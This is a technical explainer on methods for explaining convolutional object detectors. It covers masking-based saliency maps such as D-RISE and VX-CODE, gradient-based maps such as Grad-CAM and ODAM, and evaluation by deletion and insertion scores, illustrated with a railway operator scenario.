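# Explaining convolutional object detectors with saliency maps, training examples and prototypes: how the methods work, where they fail and what operators gain

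## What a detector reports and what an operator needs to know

An object detector is a program that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "person" or "car" and a confidence score. People use detectors to guide robots, monitor roads and count cells on microscope slides. Modern detectors are neural networks, which perform long chains of simple arithmetic using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights using images that people have marked with the correct boxes. The network's output doesn't include reasons, so it doesn't explain why the network drew a box around a shadow or missed a pedestrian.

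Researchers have developed several kinds of explanation to fill this gap. A saliency map scores each pixel or region of the image by its importance for one output, and it usually appears as a heat map. An explanation by training examples retrieves training images that resemble the input or that strongly influenced the output. A prototype is a reference pattern that a specially built detector learns in training and compares with parts of each new image. Saliency maps and retrieved examples are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes them for an existing detector, whereas prototypes are part of the detector itself.

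Whether an explanation is useful depends on who receives it. A developer builds or repairs the detector, while an operator acts on its output at work, often within seconds, and usually had no part in building it.

### From pixels to boxes

*What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) divides the work of most convolutional detectors into four steps. An error can enter at almost any of them.

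The detector first extracts features with a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image and records how strongly the pixels at each position match each filter. Later layers apply their own filters to the output of earlier layers, building responses to textures and shapes from responses to edges. This produces a set of feature maps, coarse grids in which every cell holds a few hundred numbers describing one patch of the image. Developers usually take this part of the detector from a network that already classifies whole images well.

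Next, the detector places fixed starting boxes, called anchors, as candidates for objects. *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) uses nine at every position of the feature map, in three sizes and three shapes, or about 20,000 for an image of 1000 by 600 pixels.

In the third step, one small network shifts the edges of each candidate to fit whatever is inside it. Another gives the candidate a score for every class and, in many designs, a score for "background". The detector keeps a candidate only if its score for some class reaches the confidence threshold, which people choose. Raising the threshold removes correct boxes as well as false ones.

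Several surviving boxes usually cover the same object, so the last step, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates. For each class, it sorts the boxes by confidence, keeps the top one, deletes every box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the next remaining box. Because NMS treats any large overlap as a duplicate, it may delete the box around one of two people standing close together. Most convolutional detectors still depend on NMS, according to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the developer's own paper on a recent member of the widely used YOLO family. YOLO26 and the earlier YOLOv10 can run without it because one branch of the network is trained to produce a single box per object.

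Faster R-CNN is a two-stage detector. Its first stage scores each anchor on whether it contains any object and passes the best to the second stage, which classifies them. In Ren and colleagues' main tests, the first stage passed on up to 300 per image. One-stage detectors skip this selection and classify every candidate in a single pass. SSD (Liu, Anguelov and colleagues, 2015) does this for 8,732 boxes on an image of 300 by 300 pixels, discards those with a confidence below 0.01, applies NMS and keeps the top 200. In the *SSD* paper's comparison, it processed 46 images a second and Faster R-CNN processed 7. The first YOLO (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015, *You Only Look Once*) predicted 98 boxes per image. It placed boxes less accurately than Fast R-CNN, the forerunner of Faster R-CNN, but mistook background for an object less than half as often.

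The network represents each candidate detection as a row of numbers. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes these as the corners of the box, a probability for every class and, where the design has one, an "objectness" score for the presence of an object of any class. The operator sees only a rectangle, a word and perhaps a percentage.

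An operator who reads "71%" as a 71% chance that somebody is there may be misreading the score. Redmon and colleagues define the confidence of a box as the probability that it contains an object, multiplied by the overlap between the box and the true one. A score of 0.45 can therefore mean a near-certain object in a loose box (0.9 × 0.5) or a doubtful object in a tight one (0.5 × 0.9). Other designs leave the overlap out.

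### Four kinds of error

Developers score a detector by comparing its boxes with boxes people drew by hand. They measure the fit with intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

Suppose the true box around a person is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 10 pixels too far right and 10 pixels too low. The two boxes share 30 × 90 = 2,700 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 2,700 = 5,300 pixels, so the IoU is 2,700 / 5,300, or about 0.51. Most people would call that a decent fit, but it barely exceeds the usual threshold of 0.5. If the box were another 10 pixels to the right, the IoU would drop to 1,800 / 6,200, or about 0.29.

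With IoU in hand, the errors have exact definitions. The cut-offs below are those of Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, a toolbox for sorting detection errors:

- a miss: an object is present and the detector does not report it;
- a false alarm: the detector reports an object where there is none, so that the box has an IoU of at most 0.1 with every real object;
- a wrong class: the box fits a real object with an IoU of at least 0.5, but the label is wrong;
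- a badly placed box: the label is right, but the IoU lies between 0.1 and 0.5.

TIDE also has categories for duplicates and for boxes that are both misplaced and mislabelled. *Investigating White Blood Cells as a Source of False-Positive Malaria Parasite Detection* (Adeniji et al., 2026) applies TIDE's cut-offs to African blood-smear images.

How much an error matters depends on the task. Bolya and colleagues point out that a doctor can correct the outline of a tumour by hand as long as the detector has found it, while a robot guided by a slightly misplaced box may fumble the object. On a railway, a loose box around a person is usually harmless unless it makes someone beside the track appear to be on it, or the reverse.

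Misses are common even on standard tests. Miller and colleagues ran Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, a one-stage detector, on COCO, a benchmark of photographs with 80 object classes, at a confidence threshold of 0.3. Faster R-CNN failed on 28.8% of the objects and RetinaNet on 32.7%. These failures include objects for which the detector drew a box with the wrong label or a poor fit. When Miller and colleagues sorted the failures with TIDE, they found that about half (47.2% for Faster R-CNN and 51.9% for RetinaNet) had no such box. Those are roughly 14% and 17% of all objects.

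They then traced each failure to a step in the detector. Most often (about 58% of Faster R-CNN's failures and 78% of RetinaNet's), a candidate box covered the object well but the classifier scored it as background. Errors in fitting the box accounted for only 2.5% and 0.1%. Even the badly placed boxes came mostly from faulty scores. In one example, NMS deleted a well-fitting box in favour of a worse box with a higher score. A miss is therefore often caused by a score that was too low, which the operator never sees.

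### The signpost and the track worker

In this invented example, an operator supervises a driverless train from a control room. A camera at the front of the train sends images to a person detector, which has a confidence threshold of 0.5. The train brakes when the detector reports a person on the line.

One wet morning, the train brakes hard. The operator's screen shows a box labelled "person", with a confidence of 0.71, around a signpost with a round plate at the top. Nobody is near it. Twenty minutes later, a track worker is crouching beside an equipment cabinet at the mouth of a tunnel. The detector generates candidate boxes around him, but the highest "person" score is 0.34, which is below the threshold, so the detector discards them all and the operator sees no box.

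In either situation the operator needs to know whether the output is wrong, why the detector produced it, whether the scene is unlike the training images, and what to do now. This list comes from reasoning about the case rather than from surveying operators, who might well have more questions in a real control room.

The first question is harder to answer than the definitions of error suggest, because they all rely on a true box that somebody has drawn beforehand, and an operator has no such box. She can check the signpost by looking at the video, but nothing prompts her to look for the track worker.

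The cause of an error matters to the operator mainly because it helps her predict what will happen next. If the round plate on a post set off the false alarm, every similar post further along the line may do the same. If a raindrop on the lens caused it, the problem may clear up in a minute.

Her third question concerns unfamiliar input, and how strange an image looks to her is a poor guide to how unfamiliar it is to the detector. Miller and colleagues tested their COCO-trained detectors on books, bottles and cups that a person rotated in front of a humanoid robot. The failure rates rose to 37.5% for Faster R-CNN and 48.5% for RetinaNet, most often because the detector confused one class with another. Miller and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training images from such angles. On photographs taken in poor light, which look much stranger to a person, the rates were 28.4% and 30.3%,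 no worse than on COCO. The datasets contain different classes of object, so this comparison is rough. Still, an operator who relied on her own sense of what looks unusual would have expected more failures on the poorly lit photographs than on the rotated objects.

The operator also needs to know what to do now. She can hold the train, let it creep forward, release it or call someone on site. A heat map doesn't show which of these to choose, so it can help her decide only by changing her answer to one of the other questions.

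A developer who receives the same two frames the next day wants to know how often the error occurs over thousands of labelled images, which component is at fault and what to add to the training data. The tracing procedure of Miller and colleagues suits this work, but an operator cannot use it because it needs the true box of the missed object as input, so somebody must already have noticed the miss. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for detectors, lists debugging by developers, legal compliance and the chance to contest automated decisions among the benefits. It also mentions greater user trust as an aim, which is doubtful for an operator because more trust does harm whenever the output is wrong.

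### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the false alarm comes with a saliency map that highlights the round plate at the top of the post. The operator will probably find this convincing, because the plate looks a little like a head. The map is plausible, meaning that it looks reasonable to a person, but it may still be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what actually changes the detector's output. To check, someone could cover the plate in the image and run the detector again. If the box and its score don't change, the map was misleading.

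A faithful explanation can also look odd. Petsiuk and colleagues' saliency maps for detected skis highlighted the ski poles, and their map for a detected sink highlighted the tap outside the box. A viewer who expects a map to highlight only the object might think the method is faulty, when the detector may depend on the surroundings. In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) hold that a good explanation should show what the model uses, whatever a human expects to see. For the same reason, Petsiuk and colleagues warn against judging maps by eye alone, which invites confirmation bias.

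The dangerous case for an operator is a wrong detection with a plausible but unfaithful map, because the map gives her a reason to agree with the detector that has nothing to do with how the detector works.

### Agreement and discrimination

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a study of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting a model's output when it is wrong and under-reliance as rejecting it when it is right. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance only when a person has the right answer first and drops it for wrong advice. This narrower definition isolates the harm that the advice did, but it requires a record of what the person thought beforehand. An operator who sees the boxes and the video together leaves no such record, so the wider definition suits her better. It also covers misses. If the detector draws no box around the crouching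 worker and she lets the train run on, she has accepted a wrong output.

An explanation should help people accept correct outputs and reject wrong ones, but it might instead make them more willing to accept any output, right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which studies how observers distinguish signals from noise, separates these two effects. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines the observer's sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), as the distance between the means of the signal and noise distributions, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a signal.

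*Beyond AI advice* (2026) carries the scheme over to AI advice, with correct advice as the signal and wrong advice as the noise. For an operator this gives

d′ = z(share of correct outputs accepted) − z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that the operator accepts wrong outputs as readily as correct ones. The usual measure of her leaning, c, is minus half the sum of the same two z-values, and a negative c indicates a tendency to accept.

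Take an invented experiment in which operators judge a detector's outputs with and without explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs accepted | 90% | 95% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 60% | 75% |
| d′ | 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03 | 1.64 − 0.67 = 0.97 |
| c | −0.77 | −1.16 |

The operators have become much more willing to accept every kind of output, correct or wrong, and slightly worse at telling correct outputs from wrong ones. If the experimenters had counted only agreement with correct outputs, they would have reported an improvement.

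Overall accuracy can hide this too. If 900 of 1,000 outputs are correct, the operators make 850 right decisions without explanations and 880 with them, because most of the additional outputs they agree with are correct. If only 500 are correct, the number of right decisions falls from 650 to 600. Explanations make no difference to the number of right decisions when the detector is right three times out of four. A detector may do much better than that over a whole working day but much worse in the few minutes when the rain is heavy or the scene is strange, which is when an operator would turn to an explanation.

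## Saliency maps made by masking the image

Covering the round plate on the signpost and running the detector again tests one guess about which part of the image matters. Masking methods run the detector thousands of times with random parts of the image hidden, so they don't need an initial guess. Most of the later methods in this section build on D-RISE (Detector Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation), which Petsiuk and colleagues introduced in 2020, or are compared with it.

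D-RISE treats the detector as a black box. It needs the input images and the output boxes and scores, but not the weights. A railway could therefore apply it to a detector bought from a supplier, as long as the software returns the full class scores.

### How D-RISE builds a map

1. D-RISE draws a small grid, usually of 16 by 16 cells, and sets each cell at random to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide), with equal probability. It enlarges this grid to slightly more than the size of the image, which softens the borders between cells, and crops it at a random offset so that the borders fall in a different place each time. The result is a mask.
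2. It multiplies the image by the mask, which sets the hidden pixels to zero, and runs the detector on what remains.
3. It compares each candidate box from that run with the target detection, the one detection that the map is supposed to explain. The highest similarity becomes the weight of the mask.
4. After repeating this for thousands of masks, it multiplies every mask by its weight and adds them all up. The sum is the saliency map.

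The similarity in step 3 has three factors:

similarity = IoU of the two boxes × cosine of the two lists of class scores × objectness of the candidate

The cosine is 1 when two lists of scores have the same proportions and 0 when they have no class in common. It ignores the overall size of the scores, so 0.8 for "person" and 0.2 for "dog" count as identical to 0.4 and 0.1. The objectness factor can reflect such an overall drop in confidence, but D-RISE omits it for detectors that have no objectness score it can use, including Faster R-CNN. For those detectors, the similarity score does not reflect the drop unless the class scores include one for "background".

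Suppose the target detection is the false "person" box around the signpost, and the train's detector has an objectness score. One mask hides the ground but leaves the plate and the post visible. The best candidate box in that run has an IoU of 0.8 with the target, class scores of 0.76 for "person" and 0.25 for "traffic light", and an objectness of 0.9. D-RISE represents the target as 1 for "person" and 0 for everything else, so the cosine is 0.76 / √(0.76² + 0.25²) = 0.95. The similarity is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.684. Because the factors are multiplied, a low value for any one of them makes the similarity low.

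We can add two more masks, again with invented numbers, and score each part of the scene by summing the weights from the runs in which it was visible.

| Visible parts | Similarity | Plate | Post | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plate and post | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0.684 | 0 |
| Plate and ground | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| Post and ground | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Sum | | 1.284 | 0.734 | 0.650 |

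The plate correctly scores well above the rest, since the detection collapses without it. The ground still scores 0.650 because it was visible in a run that also showed the plate. Using more masks evens out such chance pairings, but an irrelevant part never drops to zero. Its score equals the average weight of the runs in which it was visible, so only the differences within a map are meaningful.

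This may be one reason why D-RISE maps look diffuse. Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2024) compared maps for 1,000 detections on COCO photographs in *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels*. The brightest point of the D-RISE map fell inside the true box 88.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for SSGrad-CAM++, a method that uses the network's gradients. But only 13.0% of the total weight of the D-RISE maps was inside the box, compared with 32.0% for SSGrad-CAM++. An operator should probably focus on the peak of a D-RISE map and ignore the faint colour around it.

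### Two objects side by side

Suppose two people stand so close together that their boxes, each 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, overlap horizontally by 10 pixels. The boxes' IoU is 1,000 / 7,000, or about 0.14. A mask hides the person on the left and leaves the one on the right visible.

An image classifier gives the whole picture a single "person" score, which barely changes when a mask hides the left-hand person because the other is still visible. A map of that score therefore can't separate the two people. When D-RISE targets the left-hand detection and a mask hides that person, it compares the remaining right-hand box with the target and gets a similarity of at most 0.14. It therefore gives low weights to masks that hide the left-hand person and high weights to masks that show him, so the map highlights him.

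A saliency method designed for classifiers doesn't necessarily isolate one detection, even when it is applied to the class score of a single box. Petsiuk and colleagues tried this on the one-stage detector YOLOv3 with Grad-CAM, which weights the network's feature maps by their importance for a score. YOLOv3 uses one feature map for many detections at once, and the resulting saliency maps highlighted every object of a similar class.

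*Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Nguyen, Truong and colleagues, 2023) shows the same difference on an ultrasound image. The detector drew two boxes, but only the left one contained a nodule. D-RISE gave a separate map for each box, while the classifier methods, including Grad-CAM and LIME, marked both places at once. A doctor needs the separate map for the wrong box to find out why the detector drew it.

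### Time and resolution

Petsiuk and colleagues used 5,000 masks for most of their maps. On a V100, a data-centre graphics processor, this took about 70 seconds per image with YOLOv3 and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN. That time covers all the detections in an image, because the detector's outputs for the masked images can be reused and only the comparison with the target changes. An operator could wait a minute for a map when already holding a train, but not when deciding whether to brake.

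The size of the mask cells limits how much detail a map can show of a small object. On an image of 640 by 640 pixels, a 16 by 16 grid has cells 40 pixels wide. A distant track worker who is 20 pixels wide and 50 tall is only slightly taller than one cell, so the masks rarely hide his head without part of his body, and the map will probably show little more than a blob where he stands. A 30 by 30 grid has cells about 21 pixels wide, just small enough to begin separating his head from his legs. Petsiuk and colleagues used such grids for some of their maps and found more speckles in them, because finer masks need more runs, and therefore more time, to give an equally good estimate.

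*On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) presents D-MFPP, which hides segments of similar neighbouring pixels instead of square cells. It divides the image into these segments at several scales, hides random ones, and computes the weights with D-RISE's similarity. The plate on the signpost would probably form its own segment. Because the segments depend on the image's content, D-MFPP needs new masks for each image.

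Andres and colleagues tested it with YOLOv8 detectors in two robot workplaces, one where a person works next to a robot arm and one where a robot assembles batteries. They recommend it as an alternative to D-RISE when there is time for only a few masks. The evidence is thin because the dataset with the person had only 96 images, 18 of them for testing.

They also describe several related methods. D-CLOSE uses segments at multiple levels too, and produces less noisy maps than D-RISE. GSM-NH starts with a coarse map and uses it to guide finer ones. BODEM extends this idea to detectors that return only box coordinates, which might be all that a supplier's system provides. SODEx adapts explanation methods for classifiers, such as LIME, to work on any detector.

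### Deletion and insertion scores

With this many methods, researchers need a way to compare maps that doesn't depend on how convincing they look. They usually change parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and measure how the detection changes.

For the deletion score, the experimenters start with the complete image and remove pixels, starting with those the map ranks as most important. After every step they run the detector and compute the similarity between its best candidate and the original detection with the D-RISE formula. They plot this similarity against the share of the image removed and measure the area under the curve. If the map ranks the right pixels highest, the similarity drops early and the area is small. For the insertion score, the experimenters add pixels to an empty image in the same order, and a larger area is better.

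If the signpost image is divided into four equal parts and the map ranks the plate first, removing the parts in the map's order might lower the similarity from 1.0 to 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0. The area under the straight lines joining these points is 0.225. A bad map that ranks the plate last might give 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0, for an area of 0.8. If the parts are instead added to an empty image in the first map's order, and the similarity rises from 0 to 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the insertion score is 0.75.

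Petsiuk and colleagues computed insertion and deletion scores for all of YOLOv3's detections on the COCO validation images. D-RISE had an insertion score of 0.562, compared with 0.456 for plain gradients and 0.405 for Grad-CAM. Its deletion score was 0.044, close to the 0.046 for plain gradients, while Grad-CAM had 0.076. Andres and colleagues propose a variant, D-Deletion, for scenes with several objects of the same class. All these scores depend on how the detector responds to partly masked images unlike those it was trained on, which limits what they can prove.

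### Searching for a sufficient set of regions

D-RISE scores each pixel by averaging over random masks, and the average can hide parts of the image that matter only in combination. Suppose a patch of surfboard alone recovers a detection with a similarity of 0.40, a patch of sea alone gives 0.05, and the two together give 0.70. If the similarity for an empty image is taken as 0, the combination scores 0.70 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.25 more than the sum of its parts. Game theorists call this difference an interaction. It is negative when two patches carry the same information, because the second adds little once the first is visible.

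Several newer methods account for such combinations by searching for a small set of regions that is enough for the detector to reproduce the detection. The basic procedure is a greedy search that tries each region alone on an empty image, keeps the one that gives the highest similarity, then tries each remaining region together with that one, and so on. With 50 regions, this takes 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 trials.

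Visual Precision Search, from 2025, is a greedy search of this kind. *PhaseWin* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that it scores a set of regions by how well the set alone recovers the detection and how much the detection degrades when the set is removed from the full image. Each trial therefore needs two runs of the detector. The total is about 2,550 runs for 50 regions and 10,100 for 100.

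VX-CODE, the method of Yamauchi and colleagues, runs two separate searches, one that adds patches to an empty image and one that removes them from the full image. It can also try patches in pairs or threes, which helps at the start, when a single patch on an empty image often produces no useful response from the detector. For a detected mug, adding patches in pairs found the rim and the handle in the early steps, while adding them one at a time missed both.

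Evaluating patches in pairs takes a lot of computation, because a 16 by 16 grid has 256 patches and 32,640 possible pairs for the first step alone. VX-CODE reduces the work by pairing only the 30 most promising patches and going back to single patches once it has placed a tenth of them. In a test on 50 detections, these two shortcuts cut the time from 768 to 96 seconds per detection with almost no change in the scores. Unlike D-RISE, VX-CODE has to start again for every detection in the image.

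Yamauchi and colleagues also adapt the patches to the size of the object. They use a grid of 24 by 24 if the box covers at most 1% of the image, 16 by 16 up to 20%, and 8 by 8 beyond that. For all but the largest boxes, they search only in and around the box, up to a seventh of the image's width or height away. This saves time, but VX-CODE then can't show that the detection of a small object depended on something at the far side of the image.

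One experiment tested whether scoring patches jointly makes a difference, using a detector trained on images with a planted clue. In about 70% of the images, a square marker stood just outside the top right corner of the object's box. The rest showed the same kinds of object without a marker, and the training treated these objects as background. The detector therefore learned to rely on the object and the marker together, and its average precision fell from 83.4 to 34.7 on ordinary images. VX-CODE highlighted both the object and the marker, while D-RISE highlighted only the marker. For aeroplanes, VX-CODE's insertion score was 0.891 against 0.680 for D-RISE. D-RISE was slightly better on deletion (0.014 against 0.034), because removing the marker was enough to make the detection fail.

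They can also emphasize the box or the label by changing the weight of each factor in the similarity. With nearly all the weight on the box, the map for a surfboard marked its front and rear ends. When nearly all the weight was on the label, the map marked the rear end and the sea. For a detected apple, a map for the label alone also marked the other apples in the picture, as one would expect when the position of the box doesn't count.

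PhaseWin tries to get the results of a greedy search with fewer runs of the detector. A greedy search retests every remaining region after each choice, including those that were useless the last time. PhaseWin instead works in phases, each of which starts by testing all the remaining regions once and accepting the best. It then compares the other regions' gains with that of the best region. It discards the very weak regions, sets the middling ones aside for the next phase, and retests only the strong ones, a few at a time. When their gains become too small, the next phase begins.

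Gu and colleagues compared the methods on COCO images with Grounding DINO, a transformer-based detector that finds objects from a text description.

| Method | Detector runs | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-RISE | 5,000 | 0.441 | 0.040 |
| Greedy search, 50 regions | 2,549 | 0.520 | 0.038 |
| PhaseWin, 50 regions | 537 | 0.479 | 0.042 |
| Greedy search, 100 regions | 10,100 | 0.546 | 0.038 |
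| PhaseWin, 100 regions | 2,853 | 0.514 | 0.041 |

With 50 regions, PhaseWin needs about a fifth of the runs, and its insertion score is about 8% lower. It still beats D-RISE on insertion, but not on deletion. Petsiuk and colleagues ran YOLOv3 about 71 times a second, and at that speed 537 runs would take around 8 seconds. This estimate is rough because each phase has to wait for the one before it, so the runs can't all happen in parallel.

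Like a greedy search, PhaseWin never removes a region it has accepted, so it can miss a better set whose members look unpromising individually. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, address this by sampling whole sets of a fixed size and gradually favouring the regions that appear in the best ones. They tested this method on image classifiers and on models that answer questions about pictures, but not on detectors. They also report that most of PhaseWin's remaining shortfall occurs in images where the important evidence is split between regions.

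### VX-CODE on Faster R-CNN and DETR

The largest comparison by Yamauchi and colleagues covers two detectors, Faster R-CNN and DETR, and two sets of photographs, COCO and PASCAL VOC, with 1,000 confident detections for each combination. DETR is a transformer that extracts features with a convolutional network but then lets every part of the image directly influence every other part, so only the Faster R-CNN results concern a convolutional detector in the full sense.

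| | D-RISE | SSGrad-CAM++ | VX-CODE, single patches | VX-CODE, threes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO: insertion | 0.867 | 0.900 | 0.912 | 0.922 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO: deletion | 0.152 | 0.126 | 0.072 | 0.067 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC: insertion | 0.783 | 0.890 | 0.827 | 0.850 |
| Faster R-CNN, VOC: deletion | 0.206 | 0.140 | 0.067 | 0.063 |
| DETR, COCO: insertion | 0.839 | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.909 |
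| DETR, COCO: deletion | 0.149 | 0.114 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| DETR, VOC: insertion | 0.704 | 0.813 | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| DETR, VOC: deletion | 0.181 | 0.166 | 0.073 | 0.067 |

VX-CODE has the best score in seven of the eight rows, and its deletion score is roughly half that of the next-best method. But the comparison favours VX-CODE because it chooses each patch by the same similarity that the scores measure. It also uses a separate search for each score, adding patches for insertion and removing them for deletion, while D-RISE and SSGrad-CAM++ use a single map for both. Visual Precision Search is a fairer comparison because it also optimises this kind of target. Across 500 detections on COCO, it was slightly better than VX-CODE on insertion for DETR (0.908 against 0.900) and slightly worse for Faster R-CNN (0.901 against 0.912). VX-CODE was clearly better on deletion, where lower scores are better,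 with 0.058 against 0.088 for DETR and 0.070 against 0.120 for Faster R-CNN.

The two detectors also seem to use an image differently. For one banana that both detected, DETR needed four patches to reach a similarity of 0.91, while Faster R-CNN needed 14 to reach 0.94. This is only one image, but it is a reason to be cautious about applying the DETR results to a convolutional detector.

### Maps of wrong detections

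Operators need help with wrong detections more than with correct ones. Yamauchi and colleagues collected 200 DETR detections with the wrong label and 200 with a badly placed box. On the wrong labels, VX-CODE scored 0.707 to 0.738 on insertion, depending on how many patches it added at a time, and D-RISE scored 0.627. The gap was smaller on the badly placed boxes, where VX-CODE scored 0.780 to 0.787 and D-RISE scored 0.759.

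In one of these cases, DETR labelled a horse as a bird. VX-CODE marked the horse's body and a tree outside the box, but D-RISE and the gradient-based methods did not mark the tree. In another, DETR labelled a dog as a bird, and the map included the sky. Yamauchi and colleagues think the detector had learned to associate sky with birds because many training photographs of birds contain it. One of the badly placed boxes was around a person but also included a chair, and VX-CODE marked the person and a towel hanging over the chair.

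The maps in these examples came from the search that adds patches to an empty image. They show that the horse's body and the tree together are enough to reproduce the label "bird". They don't show that the detector would have recognised the horse without the tree, because the body alone might have been enough to cause the mistake. Hiding the tree in the full image and running the detector again would test this.

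D-RISE has also helped explain some wrong detections. Petsiuk and colleagues trained YOLOv3 on images in which a blue dot marked the top left corner of every fire hydrant's box. When they moved the dot in a new image, the detector sometimes reported a hydrant in an empty part of the background, and the D-RISE map for this false detection highlighted the dot. In another image, the detector mistook a hydrant for a bottle, and the map highlighted the top of the hydrant, which looks like a bottle top, rather than the dot.

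D-RISE can make a saliency map for any box with any label, even for an object that the detector missed. When the detector mislabels an object, users can therefore make one map for the detector's label and another for the correct one, then subtract them, but only if they already know the correct label. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for a television that the detector had labelled as a microwave, and the difference highlighted the television's surroundings.

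## Saliency maps made from gradients and activations

Masking methods need hundreds or thousands of runs because they work only with the detector's inputs and outputs. Anyone who also has the weights can make a map from a single run by computing how sensitive the output is to the network's activations.

The gradient measures this sensitivity. The false "person" box around the signpost has a confidence of 0.71. If raising one number in a feature map by 0.1 would raise the confidence to 0.73, the gradient of the confidence with respect to that number is about 0.02 / 0.1 = 0.2. A negative gradient means that raising the number would lower the confidence. Backpropagation, also used in training, computes the gradients for all the numbers in one pass, working back through the layers from the output.

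A railway can't compute gradients for a detector whose supplier keeps the weights secret. Gradients also describe only small changes. If either the plate or the post alone were enough for the detector, fading one of them slightly might not affect the confidence, and both gradients would be close to zero even though the detector needs at least one of them. NMS has no useful gradient because it either keeps or deletes a box, so these methods explain a candidate's score before NMS.

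### Grad-CAM and its averaged weights

Many later methods adapt the one that *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced for image classifiers. It uses the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Each cell in these maps holds a few hundred numbers, called activations, one for each channel. One channel might respond to rounded shapes and another to straight edges.

1. Grad-CAM runs the network on the image and records the activations A<sub>ijk</sub>, where i and j give the position of the cell and k is the channel.
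2. It computes the gradient of the class score Y with respect to every activation.
3. It averages the gradients of each channel over all Z positions to get one weight per channel: w<sub>k</sub> = (1/Z) Σ<sub>ij</sub> ∂Y/∂A<sub>ijk</sub>.
4. At each position, it multiplies the activations by these weights and adds them up: H<sub>ij</sub> = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>k</sub> A<sub>ijk</sub>). ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the map shows only evidence in favour of the class.
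5. It enlarges the map H to the size of the image.

The averaging in step 3 does little harm in a classifier, which gives one score to the whole image, but in a detector it discards the location of the detection.

Suppose a feature map has only three cells, covering a person on the left, a post in the middle and a person on the right. One channel responds to heads and another to posts. The target detection is the person on the left, so only the activations in the left cell affect its score.

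| | Left person | Post | Right person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, head channel | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Activation, pole channel | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Gradient, head channel | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient, pole channel | −0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Map with averaged weights (Grad-CAM) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Map with a weight for each location | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The averaged weights are 0.3 / 3 = 0.1 for heads and −0.1 for poles. Grad-CAM correctly sets the post's value of −0.6 to zero. But it applies the weight for heads everywhere, so the person on the right gets 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, more than the person whose detection the map is supposed to explain. The same thing happened in Petsiuk and colleagues' test with YOLOv3. Multiplying each activation by the gradient at its own location instead leaves only the left-hand person, with 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

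### ODAM: a weight for every location

Zhao and Chan (2023), in *ODAM*, use this second weighting for detectors. Because gradients at single positions are noisy, ODAM first blurs the gradient map of each channel with a Gaussian kernel, whose size depends on the size of the detected object:

w<sub>ijk</sub> = blurred ∂Y/∂A<sub>ijk</sub>, and H<sub>ij</sub> = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> w<sub>ijk</sub> A<sub>ijk</sub>)

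Y can be any number that the detector predicts for the box, so ODAM can produce one map for the class score and one for each of the four box coordinates, or combine all five by taking the highest value at each position. In Zhao and Chan's examples from FCOS, a one-stage detector, the class maps highlighted the middle of the object and the coordinate maps highlighted its extent. FCOS measures the coordinates outwards from a central point, so a map for the left edge shows which parts of the image pushed that edge further out. If a loose box makes a worker beside the track appear to be on the track, this map might show that a bag or a shadow stretched the box.

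ODAM takes about 2 milliseconds per detection, while D-RISE with 5,000 masks takes about 3 minutes per image on the same detector. ODAM would need about 40 milliseconds for an image with 20 detections, so an operator could see a map as soon as the box appears.

Zhao and Chan compared the methods on COCO objects whose boxes FCOS had predicted with an IoU above 0.9. They measured deletion and insertion by the confidence score, expressed as a percentage.

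| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Brightest point inside true box | Share of map inside true box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 92.8 | 36.8 | 26.7% | 20.7% |
| D-RISE | 73.4 | 43.4 | 82.6% | 17.4% |
| ODAM | 72.7 | 50.3 | 91.9% | 73.1% |

ODAM and D-RISE score almost the same on deletion, but ODAM scores better on insertion. Its maps are also far more compact, though compactness alone doesn't prove that a map is faithful.

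The gap was much wider on CrowdHuman, a set of crowd photographs with about 23 people in each. The brightest point was inside the right box for 95.5% of ODAM's maps but only 1.5% of D-RISE's. Zhao and Chan attribute D-RISE's failure to the dataset having a single class. The class scores then barely help to identify which candidates match the target, so D-RISE's similarity measure loses one of its factors. D-RISE could have the same problem with other detectors trained only to find people.

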